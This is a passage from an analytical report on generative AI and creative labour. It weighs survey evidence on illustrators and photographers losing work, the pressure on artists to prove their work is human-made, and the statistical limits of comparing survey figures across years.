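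These accounts show that the demand exists but not how large it is. Only 17% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents felt positive about the future of their careers, while 61% felt negative. Some of the optimists put their hopes in customers who value human work, while others expected AI's effects to pass or thought they could adapt. None of the four New York illustrators who tried AI copies of their own styles expected AI to replace them, but so small a group is weaker evidence than a survey of several hundred people.

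Artists who sell human-made work also have to convince people that it is human-made. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents called being caught using AI "a death sentence as an illustrator in any serious field" and said that art directors would immediately blacklist the artist. A false accusation could therefore do an artist serious harm. Another respondent had seen people accuse artists who don't use AI, and now records the making of most pieces as proof. A third described the "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person". The survey didn't count false accusations, which may be rare even if many artists fear them.

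Artists who hide their use of AI give clients more reason to doubt what other artists tell them, and more than half of the creatives in Envato's survey didn't tell their clients that they used it. Honest illustrators then have to spend time proving that they made the work themselves, which nobody would have asked them to do in 2021.

### Is the share of artists losing work rising?

In the Society of Authors' 2024 survey, 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to AI. The Association of Illustrators reported 32% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. Only the Association's two figures are at all comparable, because the two organisations have different members, so the three figures together don't establish an accelerating trend.

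Even those two surveys reached people differently. The association surveyed its own members in 2025, according to SmarterArticles, but in 2026 it encouraged people to share the link. Suppose 32% of artists had truly lost work in both years and the 2025 survey measured this correctly. If artists who had lost work were 1.8 times as likely as other artists to respond in 2026, the reported share would rise to 46% even though the true share stayed the same.

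The wording of the question may also have changed. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report from early 2026 in which the association and other creators' groups used their surveys to call for government action. Newswav's *Nearly three quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* says nearly a third of illustrators in that report described "losing commissions or having projects cancelled". The later finding covers work lost because a client chose AI. If these descriptions match the actual questions, the later question is slightly broader, since an illustrator can lose work that never became a commission.

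Even if the rise is real, artists may not be losing work at a faster rate. If the same people answer each survey, the share who have ever lost work to AI can't fall. If 10 illustrators in every 100 lose work to AI for the first time each year, the share goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, although the yearly number stays the same. By early 2025, image generators had been public for about two and a half years, so the first 32 points accumulated at about 13 points a year. The next 14 points took at least a year. Taken at face value, the surveys show losses spreading to more illustrators at about the same pace.

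British photographers provide a better comparison because the Association of Photographers surveyed them in both 2025 and 2026. In both years, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, but the average loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). AI may therefore be costing affected photographers more without affecting a larger share of the profession, although a few very large losses could account for much of the increase.

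The photographers' incomes also rose by 10% over the year, even though they licensed 65% fewer commissioned images, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). A photographer whose income rose can still have lost money to AI, if they would otherwise have earned more. Photographers may have replaced many small jobs with a few well-paid ones, or less successful ones may have left the association before the second survey. Only about 20% of members responded in 2026, so the two surveys may also have reached different people. Following the same photographers from one year to the next would show which explanation is right.
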